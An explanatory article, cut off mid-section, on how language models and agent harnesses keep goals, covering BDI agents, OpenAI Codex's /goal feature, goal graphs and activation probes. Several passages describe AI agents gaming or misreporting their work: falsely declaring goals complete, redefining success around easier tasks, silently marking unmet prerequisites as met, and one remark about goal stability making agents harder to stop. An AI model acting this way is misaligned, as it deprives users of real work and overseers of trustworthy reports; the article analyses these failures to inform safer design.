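# Explicit Goals and Planning in Language Models

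## What it means for a language model to have a goal

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting how a text continues. Most people use them as chatbots. A person types a request (the prompt), and the model produces one answer. Such a *prompt-response system* can answer hard questions, but it does nothing more until the next prompt. Developers also run the same models as *agents*, in a loop where the model's output triggers actions, such as a web search or a payment, and the results become new input.

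Researchers who work on explicit goals and planning study what a language model needs in order to keep a goal and work towards it. Their proposals differ mainly in where the goal should be kept. Some developers keep it as text in files outside the network. Other researchers look for it among the numbers inside a trained network, or train one part of a network to set goals for the rest. The computer scientist Yann LeCun would write the goal as a cost function, which the system minimises by predicting the effects of its actions. Many researchers doubt that the goal needs to be kept separately at all.

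### From predicting tokens to acting

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software converts the prompt into a list of tokens, and the network computes p(next token | all tokens so far) for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the list and runs the network again. This repeats until the software picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. In this basic scheme, each pass through the network yields one token, but this doesn't determine whether a pass also prepares words further ahead.

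A language model's *weights* are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Its *activations* are numbers it computes for each input. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. A goal that a user types into a prompt doesn't change the weights, but during a run it can exist both as tokens in the text and as some pattern in the activations those tokens produce.

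Training has stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to imitate text, most of it written by people. An algorithm goes through an enormous amount of this text and adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token that came next. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, uses the outcomes of the model's own attempts at a task. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring ones more likely.

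*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers train agents, describes group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that compares a model's attempts with one another. Suppose the model produces eight answers to a maths problem and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so each right answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The algorithm rescales these differences by the spread of the scores, then raises the probability of the token choices in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. Nobody has to label which steps were good. Sang and colleagues see this as the method's great attraction, because writing out every search, dead end and draft behind, say, a research report is so expensive that almost no such records exist for a model to imitate.

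With either kind of training, a model can only produce tokens. To act, it needs a *harness*, which is ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, stores state and supplies tools. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a generic harness.

1. The harness sets up a state record from the user's goal.
2. It builds an input for the model from that record, stored memories and the rules in force.
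3. The model proposes a next action or a subgoal.
4. The harness checks the proposal against the rules and repairs it if it breaks them.
5. If the proposal is a call to a tool, the harness executes it in a sealed-off environment and writes the result into the record and the memory. Otherwise it treats the proposal as the final answer and stops.
6. The loop repeats until a stopping condition holds. If it reaches a maximum number of rounds first, a fallback routine takes over and passes the problem up.

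The model still maps a list of tokens to a next token, but the software around it now carries out some of what those tokens describe.

### Wanting, planning and intending

A user might ask a language model to book a return flight to Lisbon on 14 May, landing before noon, for under £200. A prompt-response system produces one answer. The answer may be good, with likely airlines and a warning about hand luggage, but the system does not book the flight.

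Suppose the same model now runs in a harness with a flight-search tool and a payment tool. The first search finds a fare of £170, but the payment fails because the card has expired. The agent asks the user for another card, and by the time the user provides one, the fare has risen to £230. The agent searches again, finds a connection through Porto for £185, pays, and stops only when the airline's system returns a booking reference.

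A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system's actions are selected to bring about. In the example, the goal is a booking that meets the user's conditions. A *subgoal* is an intermediate state that the system pursues because it helps to reach the goal, such as having a card that works. A *plan* is a sequence or structure of actions that should lead from the present state to the goal. One reason to distinguish plans from goals is that a plan can change while the goal stays the same, as happened halfway through the example.

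In lecture notes on agent design, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) divide an agent's work into two parts. Deliberation decides which state of affairs to achieve, and its output is an *intention*. Means-ends reasoning decides how to achieve it, and its output is a *plan*. Philosophers have written at length about what makes an intention more than a wish, and most of the later work in computer science starts from Michael Bratman's 1987 account.

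A person can want incompatible things at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that, for Bratman, even the strongest desire falls short of an intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act. An intention controls conduct. People tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it, and they reason from it to the means of carrying it out. For example, someone may want both to spend May at the beach and to attend a conference. Once she intends to go to the conference, she stops weighing the two and starts looking at flights.

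Bratman then worked with two computer scientists to turn the account into a design for artificial agents. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that real agents take time to think, and the world may change while they do. An agent therefore can't work out the best action afresh at every moment. Their solution is for the agent to commit to plans. A person who plans to attend a meeting doesn't need to keep asking what to do with the afternoon. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and can assume in the rest of her planning that she will be there.

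Their architecture gives these jobs to separate parts:

- A means-end reasoner proposes ways of completing unfinished plans.
- A compatibility filter throws out options that clash with existing plans. It has to be cheap to run, since its purpose is to spare the slower process of weighing alternatives.
- A filter override lists the conditions under which a clashing option gets a hearing anyway.

In the booking example, the filter would discard a £90 fare that lands at three in the afternoon, and the override should let through a message that the conference has moved to Madrid. The designer has to decide how sensitive to make the override. If it responds to every surprise, the agent reconsiders its plans so often that it gains nothing from having them, but if it responds to too little, the agent carries on after the situation has changed. Bratman and colleagues also want plans to stay partial,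 as when a person decides to buy a book but leaves until later how to get to the shop and which credit card to use.

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) states when an agent committed to a goal may drop it. An agent has a *persistent goal* that something be true if it has the goal that this will become true, believes that it is not true now, and will keep the goal at least until it believes either that it has become true or that it never will. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes cases where the agent does the action by accident.

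*Cohen and Levesque*, an online summary of the two researchers' theory from 1994, lists seven properties that they wanted any account of intention to satisfy. One that matters a good deal for software is that an agent need not intend the side effects it expects. For example, a booking agent may have information that the ticket will use up the travel budget, but it is not trying to use up the budget. If a refund arrived, it would have no reason to spend that too.

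An agent with a strictly persistent goal drops it only once it is achieved or impossible. If the user cancels the trip, the flight is neither booked nor impossible, so the agent would keep trying to buy it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (belief, desire and intention), call such an agent "fanatically" committed. They contrast it with an agent whose commitment is relative to stated conditions, and which may also drop the goal when it believes those conditions hold. Practical software needs this third way to drop a goal. An *intention* is therefore a goal or plan that the system has committed to and keeps until it is achieved, proves impossible, or is no longer wanted by anyone.

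Cohen and Levesque's logic had other faults. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005), a thesis that tries to repair the logic, reviews criticisms by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. Under the original definitions, an agent could not intend the same action twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the thing has not happened yet. Worse, Cohen and Levesque had a theorem that persistent goals are achieved under certain conditions, and Singh argued that it implies they are achieved even if the agent never tries. A theory of how an agent keeps a goal does not by itself explain how the agent acts on it.

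The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers regard Bratman's demands for consistency and coherence among intentions as a "myth", with no force beyond the ordinary reasons for acting one way or another. That dispute need not matter to an engineer who uses intentions only to save computation. But an intention that resists reconsideration may also leave a person insensitive to changing moral reasons. Machines could have a similar problem, because the stability that keeps an agent on its task could also make it harder to stop.

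### Four conditions for an explicit goal

Saying that a program wants or intends something need not be a claim about its inner life. Creel quotes a rule from John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence: ascribing beliefs or wants to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would about a person. Alenezi similarly describes an agent's agency as a property of its architecture, not "anthropomorphic intent".

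By that standard goals are cheap. A thermostat has one. The more demanding notion is the *explicit goal*, which sits in an identifiable place and meets four conditions:

- **Readable.** A person, or another program, can inspect the place and find out what the goal is.
- **Changeable.** Someone can put a different goal there.
- **Persistent.** The goal stays in place over time, through many steps and interruptions.
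- **Causally effective.** The goal produces the behaviour, so that a change to what is stored changes the actions to match.

The last condition is the easiest to assume without testing. We can test it on the booking agent by pausing the loop after a few rounds, replacing "Lisbon" with "Porto" in the state record, and restarting it. If the agent next searches for flights to Porto, the record holds the goal. If it keeps searching for flights to Lisbon, perhaps because earlier messages in its input still mention Lisbon, something other than the record is directing its search.

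Several things that people call a model's goal fail one condition or another. The pretraining objective, to predict the next token well, is readable to developers and shaped the network, but it belongs to the training program, which isn't running when the model answers a user. A habit acquired in reinforcement learning, such as a tendency to take the cheapest fare, lasts and affects behaviour, but no one can open a file and read it, and replacing it may take more training. The user's request in a prompt-response system is readable and changeable, and it affects the answer, but it has no effect after that answer.

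Persistence and causal effect come in degrees, so some cases will be borderline. An agent can also meet the conditions and still fail to give the user what they need. For example, it may have an explicit goal but fail to find a flight, or the user may have typed the wrong date.

### Does a model need a goal of its own?

The best-known argument that language models lack goals comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). Sutton starts from McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He argues that a goal provides a standard for judging actions. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, so an agent can check its beliefs about which actions are right against what happens. A network that learns from human text has examples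 of what people said in various situations, but nothing in that training determines which continuation is right.

Patel objected that such a model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this "doesn't change the world". Predicting the tokens has no influence on which ones arrive. Sutton added that the models don't make predictions about the world in a substantive sense either, because they don't adjust when something unexpected happens. Patel thought that something like this adjustment does occur within a single run, when a model working on a maths problem writes that its approach is mistaken and starts again.

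Sutton's view is harder to defend for language models trained further with reinforcement learning. Patel pointed to the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seem to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton partly conceded this, saying that such models are "in some way given" the goal of finding the proof. But he sees mathematics as computation from known rules, close to standard planning, whereas an agent in the empirical world has to learn what its actions lead to.

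Sutton's remark about tokens that merely arrive describes pretraining well, since the text is fixed in advance, but it fits an agent badly. When a model generates text, each token becomes part of the input to the next step, and in a harness a few of those tokens may trigger a £185 payment. A goal also may not have to originate in the system that pursues it. A commenter on the forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* remarked that "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable", and a booking agent is almost purely a servant.

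Another part of Sutton's argument holds up better when applied to agents. In a 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton complained that a deployed language model's weights never change, so it learns nothing lasting from its work. He also said that researchers have yet to show a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be counterexamples. MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play board and video games by searching with a model it had learned, looks like one. Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that a system has discovered for itself.

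Sutton's alternative, as he described it to Patel, is an agent with four learned parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that identifies the current situation, and a model that predicts what actions lead to. Reward defines the goal, which can be anything from winning at chess to finding nuts. The value function lets the agent learn before it reaches a distant goal. Someone building a company may wait ten years for the reward, but each piece of progress raises their estimate of eventual success, and that rise reinforces the step that produced it.

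Software architects have reached a similar diagnosis and propose an engineering solution. Alenezi argues that the prompt-response pattern breaks down in real operations, where tasks run over many steps, tools change and regulators may want a record of who did what. Developers patched the gaps with hand-chained prompts and improvised retry code. Alenezi instead proposes treating the model as one component, a "cognitive kernel" inside a control loop, while separate software stores persistent state, maintains plans that the system can revise and checks every tool call. The strongest argument for this design is accountability, since a company can't audit a probability distribution over tokens the way it can audit a state record and a log of permissions. Alenezi relies partly on documents from companies that sell agent platforms, but uses them explicitly to show which designs are becoming common,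 not as evidence of performance. The argument therefore supports the need for control more firmly than the claim that agents built this way finish more tasks.

*Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) overstates the contrast. It describes generative AI as taking a prompt, producing an output and stopping, with no planning and no ability to correct itself. That fits the simplest way of using a model, but models can propose an approach, recognize that it fails and try another before the answer ends, as Patel told Sutton.

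The opposing case starts from a distinction that Sang and colleagues draw between two kinds of agent. In a *pipeline* agent, hand-written logic outside the model determines how the model's outputs become actions. In a *model-native* agent, the abilities are in the weights, and the agent's policy is the model's policy. They see the recent history of planning as a steady move from pipeline to model-native agents. One early system, LLM+P, left the planning to a separate program that worked in PDDL, a formal notation for actions, starting states and goals. Later, prompts got models to write out their reasoning step by step. OpenAI then used large-scale reinforcement learning to train planning into o1, and DeepSeek showed with R1 that rewarding outcomes was enough, which greatly reduced the need to supervise individual steps. Sang and colleagues describe the same change in tool use and in research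 agents. Google's first Deep Research product followed an engineered sequence of searches, while OpenAI built its version by further training its o3 model.

If models learn to plan through training, a separately engineered goal-and-planning component looks like a stopgap, and a brittle one, because a script written in advance works badly when something happens that its author did not foresee. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) partly supports this view. It argues that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge, as a hand-designed goal manager does. Sutton draws a different lesson, that language models themselves depend too much on human knowledge, but neither reading gives much support to those who would add such a component.

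The model-native case has a weakness, which Sang and colleagues partly acknowledge. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and no one has a reliable way to define one for open-ended work such as research, which requires qualities such as insight. They also warn that rewarding outcomes can reinforce plausible but false output. Training then turns an error in the reward into an error in the agent's tendencies, stored in the weights where nobody can simply read it.

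The case for a separate component depends largely on its purpose. If it is meant to help an agent complete more tasks, we should judge it by measured results, especially on long tasks, where small errors may compound. If it is meant to let a person see what an agent is pursuing and redirect it, better planning inside the network does not meet that need. In Sang and colleagues' formal definition, a model-native agent maps a state directly to an action. The Lisbon booking would be part of the input state, but nothing in the definition would let a person check that the agent was still working towards it.

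## Goals kept as text and records outside the network

A person can check what an agent is working towards if the goal is stored outside the network, in a record that ordinary software reads and updates. Programmers built agents like this long before they had language models. Many current designs keep this structure and add a language model. The record is as easy to read as before, but the model does not necessarily follow it.

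### The belief-desire-intention cycle

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) applies Bratman's idea of commitment to sequencing aircraft for landing while the wind keeps changing. The software stores its chosen landing sequence and reconsiders it only when something important changes, whereas a conventional program would keep to its first sequence whatever happened.

Their belief-desire-intention (BDI) design has three stores. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, which may be wrong or out of date. Desires are its objectives, which may conflict. Intentions are the courses of action that the agent has adopted. The agent goes round a loop, shown here for the flight-booking agent whose payment failed:

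1. It updates its beliefs, recording that the card has expired.
2. It generates options, such as asking the user for another card or finding an airline that sends an invoice.
3. It deliberates and adopts an option as an intention. Here it decides to ask for a card.
4. It executes the next action, which is to send the message.
5. It reconsiders, dropping any goal that it has achieved or that has become impossible, and then starts again.

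Rao and Georgeff knew that an idealised version of this loop would be too slow, because proving what follows from everything an agent believes can take unlimited time. Their practical systems therefore limit beliefs to plain facts about the present and use plans that a programmer writes in advance. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold, and a body of actions and subgoals. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, note that most BDI systems still select from ready-made plans rather than compute new ones.

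In these systems an intention is a stack of plans. When a plan reaches a subgoal, the software puts a plan for that subgoal on top of the stack, then returns to the plan underneath once it has achieved the subgoal. If someone stopped the booking program as it sent its message, they could see what it was doing and why, because the stack would have "get a working card" on top of "pay for the fare" on top of "book the flight".

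Plans stored like this are also easy to change. Rao and Georgeff describe an air-combat simulation that once used FORTRAN rules to represent how pilots reason. They report that a change of tactics took two months with the rules, but less than a day after developers replaced them with plans.

### When an agent gives up an intention

The reconsideration step leaves open how stubborn the agent should be. In their 1991 paper, Rao and Georgeff defined three strategies. Let φ be a state of affairs, such as the flight being booked, and let "possible φ" mean that at least one future open to the agent leads to φ. Without some of their notation for time, the rules are:

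- Blind commitment: INTEND(φ) until BEL(φ).
- Single-minded commitment: INTEND(φ) until BEL(φ) or not BEL(possible φ).
- Open-minded commitment: INTEND(φ) until BEL(φ) or not GOAL(possible φ).

A blindly committed agent keeps trying until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also stops when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent stops when the outcome is no longer one of its goals.

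Suppose Lisbon airport closes for all of May. The blind agent keeps looking for flights, while the single-minded agent stops. The open-minded agent also stops, because Rao and Georgeff have an axiom that an agent can only have goals it believes it can achieve, GOAL(possible φ) → BEL(possible φ), so an agent that loses the belief loses the goal. If the user cancels the trip instead, only the open-minded agent stops.

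An agent can also mix strategies, such as being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air traffic system that was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. Its scheduling agent was single-minded. Once it had chosen a landing order, it kept to that order, even if the wind changed, until it believed that every aircraft had landed or stopped believing that the next one could arrive at its assigned time.

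All three rules depend on what the agent believes, and beliefs can be false. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, because the rule allows only futures in which the agent comes to believe φ or keeps the intention forever, and another of their axioms says that no agent keeps an intention forever. They acknowledge that the result holds whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions, the same fault that Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's theorem. To prove that the flight is actually booked, and not just that the agent believes it is, they have to assume that the agent's beliefs are true, BEL(φ) → φ. They concede that real agents often don't meet this assumption.

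### Language models inside the cycle

Older BDI programs could handle only facts and events that a programmer had encoded. Language models can interpret nearly any sentence, but Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that nobody can simply tell a model a fact and have it permanently revise its knowledge. A traditional knowledge-based system stores facts in a database that people can inspect and edit. A BDI agent has such a database, so it combines well with a language model. Designers mainly differ over how many steps of the agent's cycle to give to the model.

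In *ChatBDI*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) use the language model only to translate between the user and a BDI agent. When a user types a message, the model identifies its type, such as a request or a question, and turns the content into a logical formula that the agent's code may recognise. The agent deliberates as before, and the model turns its reply into ordinary language. In their demonstration, a user asks an agent called giacomo to build a house. The agent runs an auction among building companies, as its original code specifies, and the house gets built. Gatti and colleagues had to add only two plans to the agent's code. They describe the BDI agent as the "intentional brain" that language models lack. They also warn that translations may be wrong, which is serious in this design because the agent would then consistently pursue a goal the user never had.

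In NatBDI, a language model also helps to choose the plan. Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, tested this design in ScienceWorld, a simple text game that simulates school science experiments. The agent's beliefs are sentences from the game's description of the scene, and people write its plans in a restricted form of English. In one plan, the agent opens the cupboard and takes the metal pot. This plan applies if the task is to get the pot, the agent is in the kitchen and it can see that the cupboard is closed. A plan for melting water can use getting the pot as a subgoal. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another matches each plan's conditions against the agent's beliefs, a step that used to require exact logical symbols.

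If no plan applies, or the chosen plan fails, a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over. Ichida and colleagues found that even a few hand-written plans made the agent far better than agents that relied on machine learning alone. However, when the learned policy takes over, there is no written plan to inspect, and an observer would most like an explanation in these situations that nobody planned for. Keeping beliefs up to date is also easy in this game because ScienceWorld describes the full state after every action, so the agent can discard its old beliefs without working out which ones are still true.

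Other designs let the model write the plans. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) extended AgentSpeak(L), a programming language for BDI agents, so that a language model can generate plans while the agent runs. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) holds, like Alenezi, that the model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but fixed software adopts, monitors and revises them.

Nowaczyk describes an imaginary agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. After an overheating alert, the model suggests that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells, and proposes a simulation. Separate software checks that the proposal is within policy, runs the simulation in a sealed-off environment, and reduces the vehicle's power only if the predicted risk exceeds a set limit. If any check fails, the software leaves the vehicle unchanged and calls a person.

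Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers will abandon beliefs, desires and intentions because language models perform well without them. They borrow the name "eliminativism" for this trend and argue that it undermines the engineering of intelligent systems. They accept that agents built without these notions perform remarkably well in experiments, and that leaving them out may produce some form of intelligence sooner. Their argument is therefore about understanding and maintaining complicated systems, so developers who only want a more capable agent could reasonably ignore it.

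### A goal record in a deployed coding agent

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. It reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands, normally stopping once it has dealt with the user's latest request. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 30 April 2026) reports that version 0.128.0 added a command for setting a goal. Codex then keeps looping until it judges that it has achieved the goal or until it uses up its token budget.

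OpenAI's guide to the feature describes the goal as a record that belongs to one thread, meaning a single session with all its messages, commands and results. OpenAI keeps the goal there, rather than in a memory shared across sessions or in a project's standing instructions, because the thread already contains what the agent needs to judge its progress, such as the files it has read and the tests it has run. The record holds the objective, the budget, an account of progress and one of four states: active, paused, complete or budget-limited.

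Codex starts another turn automatically only if the goal is active and within budget, the last turn has finished, no other work is pending and the user has no message waiting. A turn that only produced a plan does not trigger another one. An interruption pauses the goal. If an automatic turn makes no tool call, Codex suppresses the next one to avoid looping without doing any work.

OpenAI's main example is a slow checkout service. The user sets the goal of reducing p95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, to below 120 milliseconds on a benchmark while keeping the correctness tests passing. Codex finds and changes a slow piece of code, which lowers p95 latency from 180 ms to 135 ms. An agent answering an ordinary request might report this improvement and wait. With the goal active, Codex should compare 135 with 120 and continue.

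Suppose Codex's next change gets latency down to 115 ms but breaks a test, perhaps because the faster code no longer checks whether an item is in stock. The goal is still unfinished, because Codex can mark it complete only after a run that is under 120 ms with the tests passing. If the benchmark will not run, Codex should report the obstacle and not claim success.

The model can start a goal in this record and mark one complete, but only the user or the surrounding software can pause, resume or clear a goal, or mark it as having run out of budget. The user can also edit the goal's text. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that this text serves as both the starting prompt and the test of completion. These restrictions make sense because a model that could rewrite its goal could finish any task by making it easier.

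The model can close the record only by declaring success, so it has the same powers as what Rao and Georgeff call a blindly committed agent. The user can clear the goal, which provides the exit that an open-minded agent would have. None of the four states is "impossible", so OpenAI advises users to include in the goal's wording a condition under which Codex should stop and report what it tried, what blocked it and what would help. It also recommends that they specify the outcome, the evidence that would prove it, what must not get worse, which files and tools Codex may use, and how to choose the next attempt.

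OpenAI says Codex should complete a goal only after checking it against evidence such as test results or benchmark output, but the model itself does the checking. Willison noted that the feature seems to work mainly through prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn. 60ke's blog post on the source code, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, reproduces one of these prompts. It contains the objective, the number of tokens used and remaining, and instructions to perform an audit before completing the goal and not to "redefine success around a smaller or easier task". The evidence requirement is therefore an instruction that the model can fail to follow. A stricter harness could run the benchmark itself and keep the goal open until the result met the target.

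That would work for latency, but many goals have no such number. In another of OpenAI's examples, the goal was to produce the strongest possible reproduction of *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper on trading strategies learned by neural networks. The goal's text required Codex to separate what it had reproduced from what it had only approximated or could not attempt. Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations, matched a reference price and trained new networks. It lacked the original random seeds, training data and saved networks, so it could honestly report only a partial and approximate reproduction. The well-written goal made this partial failure easy to see. But this is one case that OpenAI chose, and its guide gives no figure for how often Codex marks a goal complete when it isn't.

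### Goals with their prerequisites written down

A Codex goal states the result to achieve and leaves the model to work out the steps. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) argue in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* that language models often know the relevant facts but lose track of the order in which steps must happen. They propose recording the steps as well, in a *Goal-Oriented Graph* where each node is a goal and each link connects a goal to a prerequisite.

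Their example is making a diamond axe in the video game Minecraft, which takes diamonds and sticks. Mining diamonds takes an iron pickaxe, which takes iron ingots and more sticks. Ingots take iron ore, a furnace and fuel, and so on down to actions the player can perform immediately. Without the graph, models tended to propose impossible steps, such as smelting a diamond, or to get the quantities wrong.

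Given a goal, the software finds the part of the graph closest in meaning, turns it into text and adds it to the prompt. The model uses this text to write an ordered plan. If the agent later runs out of iron, it can look up the prerequisites for iron without planning the whole task again. In the strictest version, software checks every proposed action against the graph and rejects any whose prerequisites haven't been met. Where two prerequisites don't depend on each other, the model can choose which to do first.

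Experts used to write structures like this by hand, in formal notations such as PDDL. For Minecraft, a language model built a graph of 703 goals and 1,653 links from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. GraphRAG, which stores facts about things and how they relate, used 12,388 nodes and 18,347 links for the same material.

The measured gains are large in the evaluation that Leung and colleagues cite, which covered 66 tasks at seven levels of difficulty, with 30 runs of each task. With the Llama 3.2-Vision model, the graph-based agent succeeded in 72.3% of runs on gold items and 66.1% on diamond items, the two hardest levels. No other method completed any diamond task with that model. With Gemma 3, the graph-based agent succeeded in 72.2% of runs on gold items but only 31.7% on diamond items, where the best alternative reached 11.5%. On stone items, which are of medium difficulty, it succeeded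 in 80.0% of runs with Llama, compared with 37.8% for GraphRAG.

Minecraft, however, is close to an ideal case for this method because its recipes are fixed and already written down, and a task fails if the steps are in the wrong order. Leung and colleagues also discuss medicine, manufacturing and software deployment, but their evidence comes from this one game, with two fairly small models. They cite two planning studies to argue that larger models and better prompts have not solved the problem, but both studies date from 2023, before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to plan. The results show that an explicit structure helps a weak planner a great deal, but not how much it would help a strong one.

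Leung and colleagues discuss other limits of the graph. It is meant to correct ordering errors, but a model prone to those errors builds it, so someone has to check it. Deliberately adding errors to the Minecraft graph made the agent perform worse, though the graph was still of some use. The graph also can't contain cycles, which are common in software work. In the Codex latency example, almost all the work is a cycle of changing the code and running the benchmark.

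Leung and colleagues worry most about what they call "silent goal misclassification", in which the model marks a prerequisite as satisfied when it isn't. The path through the graph still looks orderly, so someone auditing the run has no reason to suspect the false step. This is most likely for goals that are hard to verify, such as making sure that an area is safe. Their main remedy is to require evidence from the environment for important goals instead of relying on the model's own report. Rao and Georgeff's proofs assumed that the agent's beliefs were true, and that assumption fails in practice here.

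### Stating the intent before answering

All these designs need software around the model. In *Improving Language Models with Intentional Analysis*, Yin and Carenini (2025) tried a much simpler method. They began the model's answer with the sentence "Let's analyze the intent of the question and then answer." Most of the answers then opened by restating what was being asked. Yin and Carenini compared this method with direct answering and with chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to think step by step. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The first row covers five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and the others cover two small sets of hard questions.

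| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Intent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 56.8 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.5 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 85.1 | 86.2 |

Stating the intent first scored between 1.4 and 8 points higher than direct answering, but less than 2 points higher than step-by-step thinking on every model in the table. Much of the benefit probably comes from writing anything useful before the answer. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, asking for a plan first gave 60.1%, and asking the model to recall similar problems gave 59.3%. The three commercial models were tested on small question sets, so differences of about a point between their scores are hard to trust. The gain was largest in coding, where LLaMA3-8B-Instruct went from 38.7% to 48.9%, though step-by-step thinking reached 47.0%.

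Yin and Carenini then trained two small models on answers that began with an analysis of intent. This raised average accuracy on two benchmarks to 73.0%, from 72.3% with the prompt alone.

These improvements take only one sentence to produce, but the intent belongs to the person who asked the question. The model writes down what that person wants to know, answers, and stops. It does not commit itself to anything in Bratman's or Rao and Georgeff's sense, and it does not keep the restated intent after answering.

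### How far the record controls the agent

Anyone can read these goals, and anyone with access can change them. All except the one-sentence prompt also last. A Codex goal remains when the user pauses it and returns later. The software also repeats the objective at each automatic turn, which gives it some protection when Codex compresses a long conversation to save space. The goal graph lasts too, but it is more like a library of plans than a goal, because it includes the steps for making a diamond axe even when no one wants one.

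The designs differ in the causal effect the record has on the agent's actions. In a classic BDI program, software looks up the next action in the record, so changing the record changes the actions. This is always true of ChatBDI, and true of NatBDI whenever one of its written plans applies. In Codex, the record controls whether the agent automatically takes another turn, and these turns stop when the user pauses the goal. The network determines what the agent does in each turn, and it receives the goal as text among a great deal of other text.

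The test from the Lisbon booking also applies here. When the service reaches 135 ms with its tests passing, the user changes the target from 120 ms to 140 ms. If Codex keeps optimising instead of finishing, the record does not control its behaviour. A few successful edits would not show that the record controls behaviour throughout long tasks, because agents sometimes state a plan and later abandon it while its text is still in context.

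Software can close part of this gap by refusing actions, as the strict version of the goal graph does when the model attempts a step too early. The software then enforces the recorded order, but the model still decides whether each step has succeeded unless the software checks that too. A record also contains only what somebody put in it, so reading it will not reveal habits the network picked up in training.

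## Goals that can be read from a model's activations

Some researchers look for goals in a model's activations rather than in a written record. Goals there aren't stated in words, so the researchers have to find a pattern that represents a goal and then check that the pattern affects what the model does.

### Inferring the author behind a text

A language model is given only text, but what an author writes depends on the author's beliefs and goals, so a model that inferred them would predict the text better. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from this idea. It claims that, while predicting text, models sometimes form partial representations of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence what the model writes much as the author's own would.

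Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and a third type believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author, with no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict them. A simple classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's activations partway through an article. When Andreas started the network with the average activations from type A articles, 89% of what it generated was type A.

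The network as a whole has no consistent view of its small world, since its articles contradict one another. It can only imitate one author or another. If large language models work the same way, a goal in the activations belongs to the author the model is imitating at the time, and the prompt largely determines which author that is.

Andreas's evidence from real text is more limited. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it any star ratings. One number in its activations predicted whether a film review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that number high or low controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. This supports both claims, but the intention to praise or criticise a product is very simple. For more complex goals, Andreas relies on a test made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet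 is wrong. Telling a model that the answers came from a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. This shows that changing the prompt changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't locate a goal inside the network. Andreas describes the representations found so far as "narrow slices useful for specific tasks".

### Why decoding is not enough

The classifier in the encyclopedia experiment is a *probe*. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many labeled inputs and saves the activations at a chosen layer and token position, then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone and tests it on new inputs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are learned, and chooses a label based on whether the result is above zero. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic)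 Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives the example of a probe for truth, which is trained on the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" with the label "true" but never receives the sentence itself.

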